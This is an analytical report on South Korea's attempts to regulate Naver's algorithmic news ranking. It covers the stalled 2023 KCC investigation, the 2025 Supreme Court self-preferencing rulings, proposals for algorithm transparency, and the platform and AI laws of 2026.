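Naver announced changes to its news service on 26 September, the day after the formal investigation opened. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Revamps News Service... Protecting Users and Delivering Accurate Articles* describes easier access to corrections and rebuttals, clearer notices on disputed articles, and automatic closing of comments on articles about suicide. None of the changes concerned search ranking. Naver must have planned the changes before the 25th, but it may well have had the summer's inspection in mind.

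The most contentious change was to the fact-check page. Naver had given a dedicated section to SNU FactCheck, a platform at Seoul National University where 32 media organisations published checks under common rules on transparency and nonpartisanship. The new page listed any article that an outlet labelled a fact check, newest first, whether or not the outlet met a shared standard.

Naver had already told the platform at the end of August that it would end its funding. Poynter (2023), the American journalism institute that houses an international network of fact-checkers, put Naver's contribution at about $783,000 a year since 2017. Naver was the platform's only source of money, according to *科技平台資金抽走 南韓查核資源中心SNU事實查核陷入營運危機*, a report for the Taiwan FactCheck Center (何, 2023). In June, Naver had still been a sponsor of an international fact-checking conference in Seoul.

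The platform's director, EunRyung Chong, said Naver had told her that money was not the problem. Naver called the withdrawal a strategic business decision and gave no details. Several media outlets reported that right-leaning politicians had pressed backers such as Naver to withdraw from work against disinformation. Naver refused to comment when Poynter asked whether politicians had influenced its executives.

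Political pressure on Naver is plausible. A major party had sued the platform after the 2017 presidential election, alleging bias and defamation, and lost. Naver publicly supported the project in the summer of 2023 but gave it up less than two months after the KCC's inspectors arrived. But the evidence is mostly timing and unattributed reports, and Poynter had an interest in the matter, since Chong sat on its network's advisory board. Naver's explanation does not rule out politics either, because a company under investigation may have sound business reasons to drop whatever annoys the governing party.

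### A commission without members

The KCC was meant to have five members, two chosen by the president and three recommended by the governing and opposition parties. From 8 December 2023 it had only one, the vice-chairman, Lee Sang-in. The chairman, Lee Dong-kwan, had resigned before the National Assembly could vote on his impeachment, other members' terms had expired, and the Democratic Party's candidate, Choi Min-hee, had not been appointed.

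The commission stopped conducting business after a written meeting on 29 November. President Yoon nominated Kim Hong-il as the next chairman, and the Assembly held a hearing on 27 December. Officials could keep collecting evidence from Naver in the meantime, but a sanction required a decision by the commission.

The same trouble returned in 2024. By November the Assembly had impeached another chair, Lee Jin-sook, who was awaiting a ruling from the Constitutional Court, and Kim Tae-kyu was running the KCC as acting chairman. The regulator could not finish its cases, and each main party could blame the other, though both had contributed. The president had left seats empty, and the opposition was using impeachment against the sitting commissioners.

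### The promised result

On 13 November 2024 the KCC said it would finish the investigation and announce the result by the end of the year, according to Sankyung Today's (산경투데이) *KCC to Conclude Naver News Manipulation Probe This Year* (2024). KCC officials were visiting Naver every week. Kim Tae-kyu had recently gone to the company in person, an unusual step that suggests he wanted Naver or the public to notice.

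Nearly fourteen months after the formal investigation began, the KCC was also still trying to get documents from Naver and had raised the possibility of charges for non-compliance. The newspaper's report does not identify the documents or give Naver's side of the dispute, so it is hard to tell whether the request was reasonable. The newspaper also attributed part of the delay to the KCC's internal problems.

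The KCC planned to send Naver a proposed corrective order, as it had recently done with the shopping site AliExpress, and to make the final decision once Lee Jin-sook's case was over and the commission had two working members again. This plan suggests that officials expected to find a violation, though it does not mean they had proved one. The promise to announce a result within the year was optimistic, since the final decision depended on a court's timetable.

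Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the Assembly impeached him eleven days later. In January 2025 the Constitutional Court dismissed the case against Lee Jin-sook. This removed the obstacle the KCC had named, but no decision on Naver seems to have followed. The Democratic Party won back the presidency in June, and in October 2025 the new Broadcasting, Media and Communications Commission (방송미디어통신위원회) replaced the KCC.

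### Where the case stood in December 2026

The investigation appears to have produced no published finding, sanction or formal closure by early December 2026. The last substantive report on its progress is the KCC's statement of 13 November 2024. In March 2026 Digital Policy Alert still listed the case as "under deliberation", with no event after the announcement of September 2023. That listing is weak evidence, because it also omits the events of 2024. However, a fine on Naver would have been major news, so the case is much more likely to have lapsed or ended quietly than to have led to a fine that went unreported.

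In July 2026, the successor commission named Naver among eight large platforms with new duties to handle reports of false information and publish transparency reports, according to Yoo (유, 2026) in *허위정보법 적용 플랫폼 공개…네이버·구글 등 8곳*. These duties come from a law on information networks, which is different from the law behind the 2023 investigation.

Its chairman, Kim Jong-cheol, has sounded more cautious about algorithms than the KCC did in 2023. At a parliamentary audit on 12 October 2026, the Democratic lawmaker Kim Woo-young complained that the commission kept citing a lack of legal authority to act on algorithmic harms. Park (박, 2026) reported in *방미통위가 AI 알고리즘 폐해 대응 나서야* that the chairman accepted that the commission had a duty to act, but said it needed a basis in specific legislation and promised to support changes to the Telecommunications Business Act. He was speaking about general policy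 rather than the Naver case, but the KCC had threatened Naver with fines and prosecution under the same Act three years earlier.

Lee Jin-sook, by then a People Power Party lawmaker, also attended the audit. The committee voted to exclude her from questioning the successor to the body she had led, and the dispute temporarily halted the session, according to Choi (최, 2026) in *김종철 “알고리즘 투명성 확보”…이진숙 제척 논란에 국감 한때 중단*.

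A month later, a court ruling weakened one of the party's older complaints about the KCC. Prosecutors had accused Han Sang-hyuk, the KCC's chairman under President Moon, of improperly interfering in the renewal of TV Chosun's licence. On 12 November the Seoul Northern District Court acquitted Han and five others connected with the KCC for lack of evidence, as Seoul Shinmun (서울신문) reported in *‘TV조선 점수조작 의혹’ 한상혁 전 방통위원장 1심 무죄* (2026). The case did not involve Naver, but it had given some support to the claim that Moon's officials worked against the Chosun group.

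The deadline for sanctioning Naver may pass before the commission decides the case. Article 52 bars corrective orders and fines once five years have passed since a violation. If the 2021 change to outlet scores was the violation, and if later amendments have kept the limit, the deadline is the end of December 2026. The commission could argue that Naver commits a new violation each day it uses the new scores, in which case the deadline would not pass while the scores remain in use.

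## The debate over regulating algorithmic news selection

In April 2023, three months before the KCC's inspection, the People Power Party was already planning legislation to rein in Naver, mostly over online shopping. The party considered changing the legal status of companies that host online sellers, and some members wanted a new platform law to treat those companies as distributors. Either change would presumably have made Naver responsible for more of the problems on its marketplace. The Asia Business Daily doubted in a column that a commerce law would satisfy the party, whose biggest grievance was news. It cited a Korea Press Foundation report in which 86.7% of portal users chose Naver. But the party hesitated to regulate more broadly because it saw Naver as a private company that had won its position through competition.

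KCC chairman Lee Dong-kwan promised legislation on portals at a parliamentary audit on 10 October, two weeks after the formal investigation began. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Dong-gwan, Chairman of the Korea Communications Commission* (2023), he said that portals in effect act as news media. He wanted to make their operators more accountable and to define which uses of macros (programs that click or post automatically) the law should ban. A ban on macros would protect the click data that some news algorithms learn from, but it would not regulate how Naver ranks news. Lee resigned less than two months later.

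### Investigation by the state

The best argument for a state investigation is that officials can make Naver hand over its records. Otherwise, Naver can change a formula that affects much of the country's news reading and decide for itself what to reveal about the change.

The objection to the KCC's investigation of Naver is that the officials in charge owed their jobs to one political side. According to Freedom House, an American organisation that rates internet freedom, three of the KCC's five seats fell vacant in August 2023, leaving only Lee Dong-kwan and his deputy, both chosen by President Yoon. They were the only commissioners when the KCC opened the formal investigation. Freedom House gave South Korea two points out of four for the independence of its internet regulators.

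The KCC was also pressing the media directly. In early September 2023 the People Power Party reported six journalists to the police over their coverage of an interview that had damaged Yoon just before the 2022 presidential election. The KCC announced a survey of the broadcasters KBS, MBC and JTBC, and Lee Dong-kwan called for a "one-strike-out" policy that would shut down an outlet after a single false report (Lee, Cho and Jo, 2023, *From formal charges against journalists to a special investigation team*). Journalists' organisations accused the president and his party of using the interview as an excuse to suppress the press. Less than three weeks later the KCC opened its formal investigation of Naver, which the party had accused of favouring MBC. Naver could have protected itself by moving MBC down its results, even without an order to do so.

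The parties also have no shared standard of bias. Suppose that conservative outlets publish 60% of the articles on a subject but attract 45% of the clicks, and that Naver fills its first page with five articles from each side. The split is equal, but conservative outlets get less space than their share of articles and more than their share of clicks. A regulator would have to pick one of these three measures, and each party could work out in advance which one favored it. In May 2023, Lee Cheol-gyu judged Naver by whether a search for the president brought up the president's statements, a test his party is unlikely to have accepted under President Moon.

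Supporters of an investigation can reply that officials could examine how Naver adopted its 2021 rule on affiliates and whether it made exceptions. These are questions of fact that don't require officials to measure political balance. The reply is good but only partly answers the objection, because the commission would still choose which complaints to pursue.

### Publishing the criteria

A legal duty to disclose ranking criteria would make everyone less dependent on the regulator's good faith. The Democratic lawmaker Kim Nam-guk proposed one in 2021, and the current commission chairman, Kim Jong-cheol, also wants more transparent algorithms. An outlet that knew the criteria could see why its articles had dropped in the rankings and object to a rule before Naver adopted it.

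The usual worry is that publishers who knew the formula would write for it instead of for readers. Naver's own video service offers some evidence that this happens. Joo reported that when Naver rebuilt its video search in 2017, it let its video department test a demo version and produced an internal "Keyword Input Guide" covering spacing, synonyms and mandatory keywords. Within a week, the number of Naver's own videos at the top of the results rose by 22%. Some of those videos also received bonus points, so it is unclear how much the guide contributed, but Naver evidently thought that knowing the criteria would help.

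If Naver published its news formula, publishers would probably use it to raise their rankings. An outlet can easily fake freshness by lightly rewriting and reposting yesterday's article, and it can easily add keywords. Links from other outlets are harder to collect, although affiliates that Naver scores separately could link to each other. The risk of manipulation therefore depends on which criteria Naver publishes and in how much detail.

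But the video case is also an argument against secrecy, because Naver's own department used the guide while its rivals had no access to it. In news, only a large publisher can afford to test headlines every day until it works out roughly what raises an article's ranking. Publishing the criteria would at least give large and small publishers the same information.

A compromise would be to announce changes to the rules but keep the exact weights confidential. Naver could have announced in 2021 that it would score affiliates separately, and published how each outlet's rank moved, without revealing much that publishers could exploit. Someone independent would still have to see the weights to check them for favouritism.

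### Review by outside experts

Naver has responded by inviting experts to serve on three algorithm review committees. Experts can examine source code without publishing it, and they understand it better than most officials or judges would. However, Naver decides what a committee examines, and a committee cannot compel it to produce anything. The third committee seems to have published nothing.

Reviews of this kind can produce regular public reports. The Korea Internet Self-Governance Organization (KISO), an industry body, has a committee that checks the search suggestions Naver has removed. KISO's *네이버 '노출제외 검색어'에 대한 검증보고서* covers removals made in 2023 and came out on 30 December 2024. The committee does not examine news ranking, and its timetable would be too slow for election disputes because readers would learn of an unfair ranking long after voting.

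An expert review would be more convincing if the reviewers could choose their own questions and publish without Naver's consent. A law could guarantee both, but if the government appointed the reviewers, the objection to the KCC would apply to them too.

### Competition law and the 2025 video decision

Competition law avoids the question of political balance because it deals with whether a company has harmed its rivals or misled its customers. The Fair Trade Commission (공정거래위원회) used it against Naver in 2020 over shopping and video search. *부당하게 자사 서비스를 우선 노출한 네이버 쇼핑·동영상 제재* (공정거래위원회, 2020) puts the fines at about 26.5 billion won for shopping and 200 million won for video. But the video case matters for news because it raised the question of whether a company must tell others when it changes its algorithm.

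The Supreme Court decided that case on 6 November 2025, and *Naver wins legal battle in algorithm-bias case in South Korea* (Lee, 2025) confirms that the unnamed company in the judgment is Naver. According to the Fair Trade Commission, Naver gave its own video department important information about the algorithm it introduced on 24 August 2017, but gave the outside video services in its search results less information, some of it distorted. The regulator also objected that, for two years, Naver automatically added points to every video in the Theme Hall, a section of its own service.

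The Fair Trade Commission charged Naver with luring customers by deception. A company commits this offence only if it misleads customers into thinking its own product is markedly better than it is, or a rival's markedly worse. The Seoul High Court accepted the charge for the bonus points but not for the information.

The Supreme Court of Korea rejected both parts. It held that Naver had no duty to always treat other companies' videos the same as its own. A company may build its value judgments and business strategy into a search algorithm, and it does not have to disclose them to consumers or anyone else. The algorithm is unlawful only if it amounts to deception that may impair consumers' choices or harm fair competition.

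The judges noted that Naver had put the Theme Hall videos through an extra internal check, so giving them bonus points may have helped viewers. The Fair Trade Commission also had to prove that the effect was marked, but it had not shown that viewers thought Naver's videos markedly better than they were, or that views of those videos had grown markedly compared with views of all videos. Naver argued that people choose videos more by title, thumbnail and content than by position.

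The courts accepted that material stressing the importance of keywords had circulated only within Naver, but they found insufficient evidence that the company had used this advantage to mislead viewers. This finding is narrower than a ruling that companies may always hide changes to their algorithms. The charge was deceiving customers, and withholding information from competitors does not fit it well.

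Three weeks earlier, the Supreme Court (대법원) had applied the same principle to shopping search in *2023두32709 시정명령및과징금납부명령취소* (2025). Naver had changed that algorithm dozens of times, and the Fair Trade Commission had based its case on five changes that favoured Naver. The judges warned that singling out those changes could misrepresent the company's real intentions, since algorithms improve by trial and error and some bias along the way is inevitable. They also counted it in Naver's favour that it had told shoppers which factors decided the ranking and offered other ways to sort the results. The Seoul High Court resumed the shopping case on 30 April 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Naver self-preferencing case resumes in South Korea after Supreme Court remand*).

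In IFLR's *Naver Shopping Prevails in Supreme Court Appeal Regarding Alleged Search Algorithm Self-Preferencing*, Naver's lawyers, Kim & Chang, welcomed the shopping ruling as a source of legal predictability. Critics of the ruling argue that a regulator who must prove harm to competition has to wait until a dominant company has done the damage, and that sellers depend on search traffic to survive. The lawyer Jeong Yang-hoon sets out both views in Biz Hankook's (비즈한국) *Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Self-Preferencing* and expects legislation, rather than the courts, to settle the matter.

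### How far the reasoning reaches news

The freedom to design an algorithm extends quite easily to news. If Naver may give extra points to its own videos, it is hard to see why it may not score a newspaper and its television channel separately, a change that brings Naver no obvious benefit. The warning about selective evidence also applies, since the People Power Party's public case rested on one change and two outlets, a narrower selection than the five changes the court criticised.

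The exception for deception is more promising for a regulator. If Naver told readers that its ranking ignored politics while secretly ranking conservative newspapers lower, most people would call that deception. But the Fair Trade Commission would still have to show that the deception could draw customers away from Naver's competitors. A reader who wrongly trusts Naver's search results hasn't necessarily left another portal because of them.

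Political favouritism is also a poor match for self-preferencing, the practice at issue in both rulings. In *공정거래법상 자사우대에 대한 이해와 접근*, Jeong (정, 2023) uses the term to include cases where a platform favours businesses that deal with it over those that do not. In news, the nearest equivalent would be ranking content partners, whose articles open inside Naver, above search partners. That could be a competition problem, but it would affect conservative and liberal outlets alike.

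The rulings do not directly decide a case under the Telecommunications Business Act, which protects users as well as competition. But a judge could apply the court's view that a company need not announce its business strategy, and so read the Act's duty to notify users narrowly.

Han Seong-sook, Naver's chief executive when it set up the first review committee, took a similar position as the nominee for prime minister in June 2026. Asked about the manipulation of platform algorithms, Han said the authorities can impose sanctions where unfair trade is involved, according to Yang (양, 2026) in *한성숙 후보자, 플랫폼 알고리즘 조작 문제에 "불공정거래면 제재"*.

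### The partnership committee returns

The news partnership committee suspended its work in 2023 and reopened three years later as the Naver News Partnership Committee. It set a pass mark of 90 points for content partners and 80 for search partners, and kept its members' names secret. Kim (김, 2026), in *콘텐츠제휴 90점·검색제휴 80점*, reported strong opposition in the press to both decisions, citing a Korea Press Foundation study. Secrecy may protect members from lobbying, but it also prevents an outlet from finding out whether a competitor was among its judges.

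On 18 November 2026 the committee announced that it had admitted none of the year's 607 applicants, of which 148 had applied to become content partners and 459 search partners. Ahn (안, 2026) reports in *올해 네이버 뉴스제휴 심사 통과 언론사 없어* that 44 content applicants and 199 search applicants passed a first stage based on measurable criteria, but all 243 then failed a 14-week qualitative assessment. The old committee had admitted 32 applicants in the second half of 2019.

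The committee is considering lower pass marks and a guaranteed minimum number of new partners, which would mean admitting the best applicants even in a year when none reached the pass mark. It plans to publish revised rules in December and take applications from 28 December, with results due in June 2027.

These rules matter more to a small publisher than Naver's ranking does, because an outlet without a partnership does not appear in the news results. They do not affect how Naver ranks the outlets it has already admitted.

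### The laws of 2026

The amended law on information networks, in force since July 2026, concerns false information. Park (박, 2026) reported in *허위조작정보 처벌법 대상에 검색·오픈마켓 제외* that the successor commission approved a decree on 29 June excluding search portals and online marketplaces from the new duties for large platforms. The duties apply to services where users exchange information with each other, such as social networks and online forums, with an average of at least a million daily users.

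Nine days later the commission designated Naver anyway, along with Google. This is probably because Naver also runs blogs and forums, which would bring the company under the law but not its search engine. *Platforms Subject to the Misinformation Act* (Lee, 2026) reports that the commission first announced eight platforms, then corrected the number to nine by adding the operator of Daum. Besides their reporting duties, the platforms must adopt a policy on false information, but the law sets no penalty for failing to do so. Its fines, of up to 1 billion won, apply to people who repeatedly spread material that a court has ruled illegal or false.

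One commissioner, Yoon Sung-ok, warned that search companies still have a duty to block illegal information quickly. That duty concerns whether an item should appear at all, so a portal could comply fully with the law and still rank one side's accurate articles below the other's.

The law also lets platforms make agreements with internationally certified fact-checkers. In July, the broadcaster JTBC was the only certified organisation in the country, and the commission knew of no interest from Naver in making an agreement. Naver had stopped funding SNU FactCheck three years earlier.

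South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, adds little regulation of news ranking. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and it imposes heavier duties for "high-impact" systems in listed fields such as health care, hiring and lending. The list as passed does not include choosing or ranking news, although the government can add fields by decree. The Act would therefore require a label on an AI-written news summary but no explanation of how the articles beneath it were ordered.

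### The calls for action in October 2026

The parliamentary audit of October 2026 was the second under President Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party, as Park (박, 2026) noted beforehand in *올해 ICT 국감 화두는 AI·보안·가짜뉴스·미디어 재편*. Kim Woo-young, the Democratic lawmaker who criticised the successor commission over algorithms, also complained that the online content review body called the matter outside its duties and that the science ministry regarded it as someone else's job. Kim wanted the commission to lead a joint task force, according to Park (박). Song Ki-heon, the Democratic chairman of the parliamentary committee, told the agencies to stop arguing over whose responsibility it was.

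The complaint had changed since 2023. Edaily's (이데일리) *알고리즘이 주의력 해킹* (2026) quotes a charge that algorithms hack people's attention and feed them information that is 90% biased, which breeds conspiracy theories and extremism. This charge concerns recommendation rather than search, and it could apply to any video or social media service. At another audit session five days earlier, iNews24 reported, a Democratic lawmaker had pressed Naver on whether it could simply abolish comments under political news. Naver replied that comments also had a positive function.

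Kim Jong-cheol promised to support amendments, including to the network law, that would protect users' choices and make algorithms more transparent. According to Choi (최), the commission plans new rules on recommendation algorithms and labels for AI-generated content. A law limited to recommendation would cover Naver's personalised feed but not the news search ranking that the People Power Party complained about in 2023.
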